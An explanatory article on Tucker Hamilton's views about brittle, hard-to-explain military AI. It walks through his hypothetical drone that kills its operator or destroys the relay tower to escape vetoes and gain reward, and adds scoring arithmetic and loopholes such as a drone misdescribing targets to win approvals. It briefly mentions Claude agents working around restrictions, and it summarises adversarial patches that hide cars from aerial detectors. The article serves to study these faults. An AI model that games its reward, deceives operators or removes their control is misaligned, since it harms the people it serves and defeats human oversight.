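# Tucker Hamilton on the brittleness and trustworthiness of military AI

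## Who Tucker Hamilton is and what he has said about military AI

Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton is a retired US Air Force colonel and test pilot who directed the service's artificial intelligence (AI) research unit at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then led the Air Force's AI testing. He considers AI indispensable to armed forces but also brittle, by which he means easy to trick. He therefore thinks reliance on it has to be earned, partly by finding out why a system makes the decisions it does. He stated these views most clearly in a trade interview a year before he became widely known, in June 2023, for a story about a drone that killed its own operator. He then corrected the story, saying it was a thought experiment.

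### Career

Hamilton was a pilot before he worked on AI. He flew the F-15C as a fighter pilot, graduated from the Air Force's Test Pilot School and later commanded the F-35 Integrated Test Force at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to IDGA's *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, a speaker biography from a defence conference organiser, he has more than 2,000 flying hours and saw the F-35 through the end of its development and demonstration phase. Both his degrees are in aerospace engineering.

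He learned of the Department of the Air Force-MIT AI Accelerator while on a fellowship at MIT, and applied to run it. The unit, whose projects began in January 2020, places Air Force and Space Force personnel in MIT research teams. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT*, 16 service members worked with about 140 faculty, researchers and students on ten projects, each of which had to have both civilian and military uses. In 2022 Hamilton took command of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which tests aircraft and munitions, and he also served as the Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations. By November 2024, when he was the guest on the Ecosystemic Futures podcast episode *AI and Autonomous Systems* (2024), he had retired from the service and was chief executive of STEM-ed, an education non-profit.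 He has since written a book, *Unlocking the Last 20%*, listed for March 2026, but its publisher, BenBella Books, describes it as a guide to personal achievement.

This background gives him authority on how pilots and test organisations come to rely on a new system, but less on machine learning as a science, because he directed a unit that worked with researchers and was not a researcher himself. He acknowledged this gap when he told the magazine that the accelerator's reservists, several of whom ran AI companies in civilian life, could understand the technology better than most people in the military.

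### Written rules and learned behaviour

Most of the software in an aircraft consists of rules that a programmer wrote. Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, gave Prince the example of a car's cruise control in *The AI Test Force*, a feature for the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*. The driver sets 30 miles an hour, and the software holds that speed until the driver changes it. Such rules work in predictable surroundings, but nobody could write a complete set for driving through central New York, where pedestrians step off the kerb and cyclists ride outside their lanes.

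Machine learning avoids this problem. Engineers give a program many examples, or a lot of practice, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it (often millions of them) until its outputs are mostly right. The resulting program, called a model, turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as "truck". The Forge, an Australian defence journal, points out that such a model contains no line of code of the form "if X then do Y". An engineer can read the rule that made cruise control hold 30, but has nothing comparable to read when a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

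Brittleness comes from the same process. A model learns whatever patterns held in its training examples, and some of those patterns may be accidents of the examples. A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions but tends to fail when its inputs change slightly or when somebody tampers with them. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well under changed conditions and deliberate interference. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

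Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system made a particular decision. Standards for it vary. King's College London sets a high standard for the related idea of interpretability, which is that someone can translate what the system has learned into plain English. Few large models come near meeting it. According to The Forge, explainability matters to the military because officers have to justify decisions in war to their commanders, political leaders and the public, and saying that a model scored something as hostile is a poor justification.

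Hamilton's drone story depends on a way of training models called reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, which is a score the designers have chosen. Suppose a program is learning to land a simulated aircraft. It gains points for staying on the approach path and loses points for a hard touchdown, and after a very large number of attempts it lands in whatever way has scored best. The score is only a stand-in for what the designers want, so if some odd manoeuvre collects the points without producing a good landing, training will favour it.

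Operational trust is the willingness to rely on a system in real missions. Only reliability can justify this trust, so people can trust a system too little or too much. A crew may refuse a system that would have saved them, or rely on one that fails when conditions change.

### The 2022 interview

Hamilton gave his fullest known statement to Defence iQ, a trade publisher and events company, while he was still at MIT. *Interview with Director of the Department of the Airforce-Artificial Intelligence* is behind registration on Defence iQ's site, except for an opening paragraph about his career. According to a promotional notice, Defence iQ's *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, he discusses the potential and limitations of AI in defence. The sentences people now quote reached the wider public through news reports in June 2023, after the drone story led journalists to look for his earlier remarks.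 Those journalists were looking for warnings, so their selection probably makes the interview seem gloomier than it was.

His claim that AI is indispensable survives in a single sentence. DroneXL (2023), a drone news site whose report appears to draw on the Guardian's, quotes him as saying that AI is "not a nice to have", that it is no fad, and that it is "forever changing our society and our military". As evidence this is thin. It tells us what he believed about the direction of things, and it supplies no case in which a force without AI lost to a force with it. It was also close to official opinion at the time. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed mostly by Congress, had concluded in March 2021 that the United States must adopt AI "quickly and responsibly" for national security, and had proposed raising the Defense Department's AI spending from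 $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025. (Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was also a leading investor in a defence AI company.)

*Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…*, a report by the military news site The War Zone, quotes Hamilton as saying that AI is "very brittle", which he explained as "easy to trick and/or manipulate". His explanation is narrower than the engineering sense of the word, which also covers failures nobody intended, such as those caused by fog or a sensor that has drifted. An air force has good reason to put deliberate attacks first, since an enemy will look for inputs that make a target recogniser fail. Hamilton was speaking of AI in general. He named no system and gave no failure rate, so a commander could not tell from his statement alone whether the program in a given aircraft is fragile or fairly solid.

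This was not an unusual thing for an officer to say in 2022. By then the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, had publicly released a set of tools called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception to help developers defend their models against such tricks.

In the next sentence that The War Zone quotes, Hamilton offered two remedies that people still had to develop: ways "to make AI more robust" and "more awareness on why the software code is making certain decisions". The second describes explainability, though that term comes from DroneXL's paraphrase. "More awareness" is a modest request, well short of the plain-English standard.

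He did not say in these words that the military should hold AI back until the remedies exist. Readers often infer this, which is reasonable given that he is a test pilot. The two remedies also differ more than his sentence suggests, because a model can be robust without people understanding how it works, or vice versa. Understanding helps with brittleness by letting engineers predict failures. If they discover that a target recogniser has been responding to the shadow under a vehicle instead of the vehicle, they can predict that it will fail at noon. He does not say in the quoted passages whether people need that kind of understanding before they rely on a system, or whether a long record of good performance would be enough.

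In The War Zone's version, Hamilton calls AI a tool that nations must wield to transform themselves, then warns that it will be "our downfall" if they address it "improperly". An ellipsis separates the two statements, which may mark a pause or a cut. It is unclear what counts as improper. A country could address AI improperly by fielding unreliable weapons, or by moving so slowly that a rival overtakes it. Hamilton made the remark a year before June 2023, when it looked like a prediction of machines out of control because it appeared next to a story about a murderous drone. Since he also says that nations must wield AI, a fear of falling behind fits his words at least as well.

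### Before the interview and after it

In an interview published by Air & Space Forces Magazine in January 2022, Hamilton focused on trust. He compared AI with an automatic system that keeps fighters from hitting the ground, which pilots had at first distrusted. The aim, he said, was to develop AI so that "society can trust in the outcomes". He was speaking of the public's trust, not the operational trust of crews and commanders. A person can judge outcomes from a track record without knowing why the software produced them. In the Defence iQ interview, however, Hamilton wanted those reasons to be known. The positions are compatible, but someone who held only the January one could accept an opaque system that had a good enough record.

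In the January article, Hamilton also said that the pace of algorithm development did not worry him. He wanted money for data infrastructure, above all for sharing data securely across the Defense Department and the rest of the government. He was repeating a finding of the national commission, which had complained of weak data practices and inadequate networks. This is in slight tension with the call for new ways to make AI robust, which is partly a call for better algorithms. Perhaps he had in mind that more and better data can make a model less brittle, but he did not make that connection in the remarks the magazine printed.

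The magazine's earlier profile of the accelerator shares several quotations with the January article, so the two are closer to one source than two. The profile adds that Hamilton saw AI as a "tool that enhances all other capabilities" and expected it to be best at "teaming with humans". His example was a pilot receiving information that a computer had picked out and a human could not have. Human-machine teaming, the usual term for people and AI systems sharing a task, recurs in nearly everything he did afterwards.

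Fewer of Hamilton's own words are on record from 2023 onwards, because much of the material is audio that others have summarised. According to Full Fact's fact-check *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, the hosts of his May 2023 talk in London reported that he cautioned against relying too much on AI because it is so easy to trick and deceive. This closely matches the 2022 interview. He was also a guest on Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast, while he was the Air Force's AI test chief. The museum's list of takeaways is more reassuring, describing AI as less scary than films make it seem and as only software and mathematics that follows narrow rules set by people.

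That last point, if Hamilton put it that way, needs qualifying. People choose the training goal and the limits on what a system may do, but they do not write the behaviour that training produces. If they did, there would be little need for "more awareness" of why the code decides as it does. The museum also lists the argument that AI will probably never be fully autonomous because it inherits human bias. Bias is a good reason to keep people supervising a system, but it is hard to see how it would prevent anyone from building an autonomous one.

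*Airman Magazine* interviewed Hamilton for its podcast during the same period. In *At Altitude*, Eddins says the interview covers the state of AI in the Air Force, current research and testing, and the future force. An AI application wrote the short summary of Hamilton's views that accompanies the recording, so its wording cannot be taken as his. The summary focuses on collaboration, ethics and workforce training and does not mention brittleness, but three sentences about a long interview are very weak evidence that he had dropped the subject.

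After Hamilton retired, the hosts of *Ecosystemic Futures* said their episode with him was about "justified confidence" in AI, which is the show's phrase and is close to warranted operational trust. Davies, who hosts the podcast *10 Percent True*, lists a wider range of topics for a later conversation: whether AI should ever control lethal weapons, keeping AI out of nuclear decisions, and whether pilots will lose their skills as automation grows.

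Across these years Hamilton treated AI as a tool that the military has to use, and he kept returning to the question of trust. He warned in both 2022 and 2023 that AI can be tricked. His emphasis seems to have shifted, however. At MIT he talked about data, education and getting airmen to adopt machine learning, while from 2023 he talked more about ethics and limits on lethal use. Some of that shift must be due to who was interviewing him, since a magazine writing about Pentagon budgets will hear about infrastructure and a podcast host will ask about killing in the wake of the drone story. The Air Force itself continued to pair enthusiasm with caution. LeMay Center's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* announced Air Force doctrine note 25-1, which sets out both the promise and the risks of AI.

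### Did he call for testing?

Hamilton's quoted remarks from 2022 do not mention testing, either in the interview sentences quoted by The War Zone and DroneXL or in the January article. In that article, David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, raises the subject. He wanted governments and universities to set up centres where allies could verify military AI against agreed standards.

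Hamilton's post as AI test chief doesn't show whether he had testing in mind when he said "more robust" either, because he started work at Eglin after the interview. His earlier career is better evidence. He had run the F-35's test flying, so he very likely assumed that somebody would check for robustness. According to Davies's notes for the later podcast, which don't quote him, Hamilton discussed how militaries test AI safely through millions of simulations, so he was certainly explaining the practice by then.

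Valpiani, a colleague of Hamilton's, told Prince in 2024 that people find learned algorithms hard to scrutinise, and that the algorithms may give quite different results when the same request is made twice. He said the Air Force therefore needs a safer setting in which to test and develop them before it can be certain they are usable in less controlled ones. Hamilton very likely agrees, but the full argument on record is Valpiani's.

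## The 2023 drone story as a thought experiment

Hamilton told the drone story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on combat air and space, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a very long report by the Society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, covers his talk in a few paragraphs near the end. After his warning that AI is easy to trick, they add, apparently still paraphrasing him, that it creates "highly unexpected strategies" to achieve its goal.

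In Hamilton's story, a drone was assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused to let it destroy a site it had found. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton concluded that nobody can discuss AI and autonomy without talking about ethics.

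### The correction

The printed version did not mark the story as hypothetical. Robinson and Bridgewater introduced it as "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton in the first person: "We were training it in simulation". Readers understandably took this for an account of an Air Force experiment, since Hamilton commanded a group that tests drones. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed…*, traced one widely seen retelling, an Instagram video about a drone with "a mind of its own", to the Society's write-up.

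On 2 June the Society added a notice to say Hamilton had told it that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated, and would not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome". The same day the Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that any such simulation had taken place. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes her statement that Hamilton's comments were "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal".

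These two explanations don't quite fit together, because Hamilton blamed his own wording and the Air Force blamed the people who repeated it. His account is more convincing, given the first-person sentences. Robinson and Bridgewater were condensing a longer talk and may have left out a remark that framed the story as imaginary, but then Hamilton would have had little reason to say he misspoke.

Hamilton and the Air Force agree that the test did not happen, and nobody has produced evidence against them. The War Zone pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure simulation at Eglin. That is a fair objection to Stefanek's denial but a weaker one to Hamilton's, because he commanded the operations group there. Full Fact had no details about the thought experiment's origin outside the military, so readers cannot check the original for any assumptions Hamilton left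 out on stage.

### Working through the reward

Hamilton gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of the mission's ten sites. A drone that obeys destroys seven sites and earns 70 points. If the operator dies before any veto arrives, the drone can destroy all ten and earn 100. The designers gave no points for obedience, so nothing in the score offsets the extra 30.

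Now the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator. That plan earns only 50, less than the 70 for obeying, so training stops favouring it. But destroying the tower also stops the vetoes by cutting the link, and it still earns 100 because the designers set no penalty for it.

Killing the operator gains the drone 10 points for every veto it avoids, so the drone gains more by killing a more cautious operator. A fixed deduction of 50 points is enough to deter it only if the operator would veto fewer than five sites. With six vetoes, obeying earns 40 points and killing the operator earns 50.

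A better fix is to award 10 points only for a strike the operator has authorised. Obeying still earns 70. Cutting the link at the start earns nothing, because no authorisations get through, and cutting it after the seventh approval earns the same 70 as obeying. The drone therefore gains nothing by cutting the link at any point in the mission.

| What the drone does | 10 points per site destroyed | 10 points per site destroyed, minus 50 for killing the operator | 10 points per authorised strike, minus 50 for killing the operator |
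|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the three vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator at the start | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Cuts the link at the start | 100 | 100 | 0 |

This scoring still has loopholes. A drone that waits for its seven approvals and then also destroys the three vetoed sites loses nothing, because an unauthorised strike scores zero. Deducting 10 points for each unauthorised strike would lower its total from 70 to 40. A subtler problem arises if the drone also describes the targets to the operator. Each extra approval is worth 10 points, so the drone gains by making a doubtful site look like a clear threat. In Hamilton's story, too, the designers close one loophole and then discover another.

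### What the story takes for granted

The drone in the story can fire without a "go" from its operator. Robinson and Bridgewater write that the human had the final decision, yet killing the human lets the drone carry on, which makes sense only if the drone may fire when it receives no answer. If the weapon needed a signal that only the operator could send, a drone that killed the operator or cut the link could not fire, and it would earn no points even under the original careless scoring. The War Zone also noticed this problem and asked whether the drone was supposed to be able to rewrite its own parameters in flight.

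The drone in the story can also attack its own side. The War Zone asked why designers would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could rule out such attacks by geofencing, which means programming a system with areas where it may not act. It also asked about fail-safes, such as an isolated remote kill switch or a way to shut off the weapons, engine or sensors. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, similarly said in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* that designers include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" on the first.

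The system also has to discover these moves during training, because reinforcement learning can favour only actions the system has tried. For a drone to learn that killing the operator increases its reward, somebody must have built a simulation in which the operator has a location, the drone's weapons can hit it, and hitting it stops the vetoes. If the programmer has the simulator issue the vetoes directly, there is no operator to kill. The BBC also reported suggestions on social media that any such test would more likely have been a scenario planned in advance than a case of machine learning.

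Hamilton's phrase "started realising" makes the process sound more like a human plot than it would be. Paul Scharre, who has written several books on military AI, discussed this in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled…* (2023). He said reinforcement learning systems often do surprising things because they take directions literally or find "hacks in their reward system", but rarely because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controllers. His example was a program that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game before the last brick could fall and end it.

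Hamilton could defend his story while granting that nobody should build the drone it describes. The story concerns what happens when designers rely on points to restrain a system, and he would want a design team to ask The War Zone's questions. Some of the safeguards are also less reliable than they sound. A geofence protects only the places that somebody put on the map, and a designer who remembers the operator and the tower may forget the aircraft that relays the signal. A kill switch that uses the same link as the vetoes fails when the tower does, which is presumably why The War Zone specified an isolated one.

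It is also plausible that a drone might fire without a "go". Enemies jam radio links, so an air force has a good reason to want drones that carry on when the link drops. The War Zone expected people to see the operator increasingly as a hindrance, because drones become more effective as they gain autonomy. But the story works best as a warning about systems restrained mainly by the score. It has little force against a weapon that physically cannot fire without a fresh authorisation, unless the drone can forge one.

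### Misspecified goals and brittleness

In the Society's report, the story comes right after the warning that AI is easy to trick, but nobody tricks the drone, which identifies the missile sites correctly and carries out its plan. The fault is a misspecified goal, meaning that the designers stated the drone's objective badly. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, connected the story with what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the broader worry that powerful systems will do things people did not want. Hamilton's complaint in 2022 was about brittleness, which is a different fault. A brittle drone could have exactly the goal its designers intended and still attack a painted decoy because it mistook it for a missile launcher.

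Brittleness and misspecified goals need different tests. Testers look for brittleness by keeping the task the same and changing the system's inputs. They add fog, degrade a sensor, or have a colleague playing the enemy tamper with the image, and then count the mistakes. The drone in Hamilton's story could pass all of these tests. Testers can look for a misspecified goal by leaving the inputs clean and varying the situation, especially how much the system loses by obeying.

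The invented mission shows how easily testers could miss the problem. If the operator vetoes nothing, an obedient drone earns the full 100 points and gains nothing by attacking the operator, so a thousand such missions would show a perfect record. With the 50-point penalty in place, killing the operator raises the drone's score only if there are at least six vetoes. Testers would therefore need missions in which the operator refuses often. They would also have to check what the drone did, not just its score, because under the original scoring the worst missions get the highest scores. Such tests should be run in a simulator, and Probasco's first reaction to the story was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation".

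Greater capability probably affects the two faults differently as well. A better target recogniser should make fewer mistakes, while a better planner may find a loophole in its score more quickly. Hamilton proposed two remedies in 2022. Making AI more robust would not fix the fault in his drone. Knowing why the software makes its decisions might help, since engineers who could see that a plan depended on destroying the tower would have a chance to stop it. The faults can also combine. If an enemy forged the operator's "go", the drone would be acting on a false input, and a scheme that awards points for authorised strikes would reward it for doing so.

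### What a thought experiment can establish

A thought experiment can show what follows from a set of assumptions. If silence counts as permission and only destroyed sites earn points, a drone can score higher by silencing its operator than by obeying, and penalizing one way of silencing the operator leaves other ways open. Running a simulation would not make this conclusion more certain, so to this extent Hamilton was right that the Air Force did not need to run one.

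Hamilton could not learn from the arithmetic how often training would produce such a plan, or whether anyone is building a weapon that meets the assumptions. Calling the outcome "plausible" depends on both, and he offered no evidence about either. The Society's notice makes the stronger claim of "likely outcomes", which a thought experiment cannot support. Scharre made a more modest judgement in DefenseScoop. He thought it was a good thought experiment because systems do sometimes behave in surprising ways, and he wanted people in the military to try to anticipate what might go wrong.

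Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. He said the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, under Directive 3000.09, "would have caught anything like this". He may well be right about a weapon on its way into service. But reviewers catch the faults they think to look for, and having a review process has no bearing on whether a training run could produce the behaviour. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office helped revise the directive, argued that the story should increase confidence because it showed the department thinking about safety problems before it had run a simulation. This gives his department too much credit, since an officer can notice and describe a danger without there being a defence against it.

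Telling the story in the first person did harm because it made an argument look like an observation. Readers who believed the Air Force had run the test had no reason to ask about its assumptions. Shanahan thought the retraction did little to reassure people who already distrusted the military on AI, since they concluded that it could have happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which the company's Claude models, working as AI agents that carry out tasks with some independence, took actions they should not have, with minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved…* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of these were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of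 stopping. The cases make the general pattern in Hamilton's story more credible, but they did not involve weapons and do not show that an armed drone would attack its operator.

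## What controlled experiments show about tricking AI and explaining its decisions

Researchers can test two claims Hamilton made in 2022: that AI is easy to trick, and that knowing why it makes its decisions would help people rely on it properly. Laboratory experiments support the first claim well, but outdoor experiments support it less clearly. The evidence on the second is mixed, because explanations sometimes help people catch a model's mistakes and sometimes only make them more confident.

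### Why a small change can fool a model

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose one has 10,000 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel, and labels a picture "truck" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If someone raises the brightness by 0.01 at every pixel with a positive weight and lowers it by 0.01 at every pixel with a negative weight, each change adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, to the total. Together, the 10,000 changes add 1.

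If the same shifts go up or down at random, most of them cancel out. The total then typically moves by 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, which is 0.01. A change in the worst direction therefore moves the total a hundred times as far as a random change of the same size. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million pixels it would be 1,000.

Whether a change of 1 in the total matters depends on how large the totals usually are. If the pixel values vary independently around zero with a typical size of 1, the total's typical size is also about 1. Changing each pixel by one per cent of its typical size could then reverse a large share of the decisions.

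Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Modern neural networks are nonlinear, but they often respond in a roughly linear way to small changes in a given picture. An attacker needs to know which way to shift each pixel, and can otherwise only shift them at random. This requirement protects a model less than it might seem to, because researchers have developed attacks that need "progressively less knowledge" of the system, according to DARPA's *GARD*. *GARD* describes the deception programme that was already running when Hamilton gave his interview.

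This classifier is easy to fool even though its decisions can be explained. An engineer can read every weight in it and say exactly why it called a picture a truck.

### Hiding cars from an aerial detector

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that finds cars in overhead images, a task similar to one a surveillance drone might perform. They inserted patterned patches into the images, some random and others optimised by computer to lower the detector's confidence that a car was there. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects in the right place without false alarms. It scored 56 on unaltered images.

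| Position of the patches | Score with random patterns | Score with optimised patterns |
|---|---|---|
| On the car's roof | 20 | 4–6 |
| Around the car | 27 | 5–7 |
| On two sides of the car | 40 | 6–11 |

The optimised patterns left the detector almost unable to find cars, but the random ones also did a lot of damage. On the roof, a random pattern lowered the score by 36 points and an optimised one by 50 to 52, so most of that loss came from covering part of the car. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimisation. That is clearly right for the patches at the car's sides, where random patterns lowered the score by 17 points and optimised ones by at least 45. It is also right for the detector's confidence, which a random roof pattern cut by 29 per cent and the best optimised one by 73 per cent.

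The detector also failed when nobody was trying to deceive it. Woo and Lee simulated ordinary changes in conditions by giving each image brighter or darker light, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. With no patches present, this lowered the score from 56 to 34. An air force would encounter such conditions far more often than printed patterns. Optimised patterns still worked in the same simulated weather, reducing the score to between 6 and 14.

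These figures describe something near the worst case. Woo and Lee assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector, including its weights, which an enemy would have to steal or recover from a captured drone. They tested only one detector, YOLOv3, whose design dates from 2018, and a newer one might do better.

### From image files to the outdoors

An outdoor attack has to work despite printing, changing light and a moving camera. The outdoor results that Woo and Lee include appear to be older than the rest of their work. They cite Du, Chen and colleagues' *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) for these results, and the numbers of video frames in the two papers match exactly. The experimenters put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park.

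With a pattern on the roof, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its usual level, depending on the car, the place and the light. This does not always hide the car, because a detector reports anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Patterns around the car had lowered confidence most in the digital images, but outdoors they did worse than patterns on the roof, probably because of small errors in placement and angle. The digital results were therefore an unreliable guide to which attack would work best outdoors. The test height of sixty metres is also very low for a military surveillance aircraft, which may carry other sensors besides cameras.

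DARPA's work also moved from the laboratory towards the field. Under GARD, its programme to defend AI against deception, DARPA (2021) publicly released tools that included a testbed and datasets for evaluating defences. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the agency later passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

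A newer 24-month programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises outside the laboratory. Previously, researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks where they controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for part of SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

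DARPA states in its description of SABER that attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Hamilton therefore had no public evidence that an enemy could easily trick a fielded system, but there is also no public evidence that such systems are safe.

### Learned flight controllers

Programs that learn to fly an aircraft have done better in experiments than image detectors. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a controller trained in simulation against an opponent that altered the aircraft's aerodynamics as harmfully as the rules allowed. The controller followed its path better than a baseline controller under both random disturbances and the worst ones the opponent could find, and it used 6 to 7 per cent less control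 effort.

*ARMOR* (2025) uses two stages to train a controller to cope with false sensor readings. A "teacher" version first learns with information about the attack, and a "student" version then learns to cope without it. When there was no attack, both versions earned about the same reward as an ordinary learned controller, so the protection did not measurably reduce performance in normal flight.

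Such training has limits. According to *ASGARD* (2026), earlier researchers retrained a controller against attacks that corrupt its commands, which made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. In the fixed-wing experiment, the simulated opponent tended to use the largest disturbances the engineers allowed. The controller's good results are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle larger disturbances, which a damaged wing might cause.

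### Whether "very brittle" still holds

AI has improved a great deal since 2022, and the best general-purpose models now rarely fail an easy question on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent they are. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but need the same skill.

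The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model passed a whole family of four questions, which meant answering each one correctly four times out of four, or sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 per cent. Part of that drop is expected, because a small error rate adds up over sixteen attempts. If the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scattered its 2.2 per cent of errors at random, it would have passed a family only about 70 per cent of the time. It passed 92 per cent of the time, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions.

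Testers can find recurring errors more easily, provided they ask the right question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 in total. Using a second model to check the first may therefore not help, since both may fail on the same question.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all the models. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with symbols. For Gemini 4 Carbon, moving from low to high reasoning effort added 42 points to its consistency on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3 points on visual tasks. This is uncomfortable for armed forces, which want AI largely to interpret sensor imagery.

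However, the benchmark tests general models, not military ones. A target recogniser has a narrower job and specialised training, so it could be either more reliable or less. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so the benchmark's error rates are higher than a random set of easy questions would give.

"Very brittle" is now too broad a description of AI in general. It still fits image detectors, at least older ones, when the attacker knows their inner workings. It fits poorly for learned flight controllers that engineers have trained against disturbances, and for the best general models when they answer simple written questions. No public measurements settle whether it fits military systems in service.

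### Whether explanations improve reliance

To rely on an AI system properly, people have to accept its answer when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes people agree more often will help them accept right answers but make them worse at overruling wrong ones, so experimenters need to measure both.

DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021), Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help.

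Later experiments also found that the task matters. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and was 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, even though their accuracy had not improved.

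Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the American law school admission test. They gave 80 people an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also read its written explanations scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI alone or any other group. The explanations also raised the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent.

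The most likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but can't easily check a paragraph about a visual pattern. The two tasks also used explanations from different models, which may account for part of the difference. If being able to check the explanation is what matters, Hamilton's remedy would help an analyst reviewing a written intelligence assessment more than a crew looking at a label on a blurred image.

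In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that used photographs and written specifications. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate by making them follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The AI was right three times out of four, so following it more often could improve someone's accuracy even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

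Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. People followed the AI more often when the two agreed, even though the experimenters had made sure that agreement was no indication of whether the AI was right. Disagreement did not change people's behaviour. A cockpit display showing that radar and camera agree might persuade a crew in the same way. Agreement between real sensors is often good evidence, but not when the same decoy has fooled both.

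Explanations seem to work better when they point to something a person can inspect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12 per cent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to express more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence expressed less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone to the evidence first.

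The most encouraging military example is in *FTCN Replay* (2025), an article in the electronic-warfare journal JED. In it, Jeff Druce of the contractor Charles River Analytics describes user studies with reinforcement-learning agents that did well in some situations and badly in others. People who had explanations understood the agents better and became better at deciding when to use them. Druce's team develops the explanation system, so it has an interest in the result, and the article gives no figures. But explanations may help more when people are learning over time where an agent fails than when they are judging one answer on the spot, and that kind of learning is closer to what a squadron does with new equipment.

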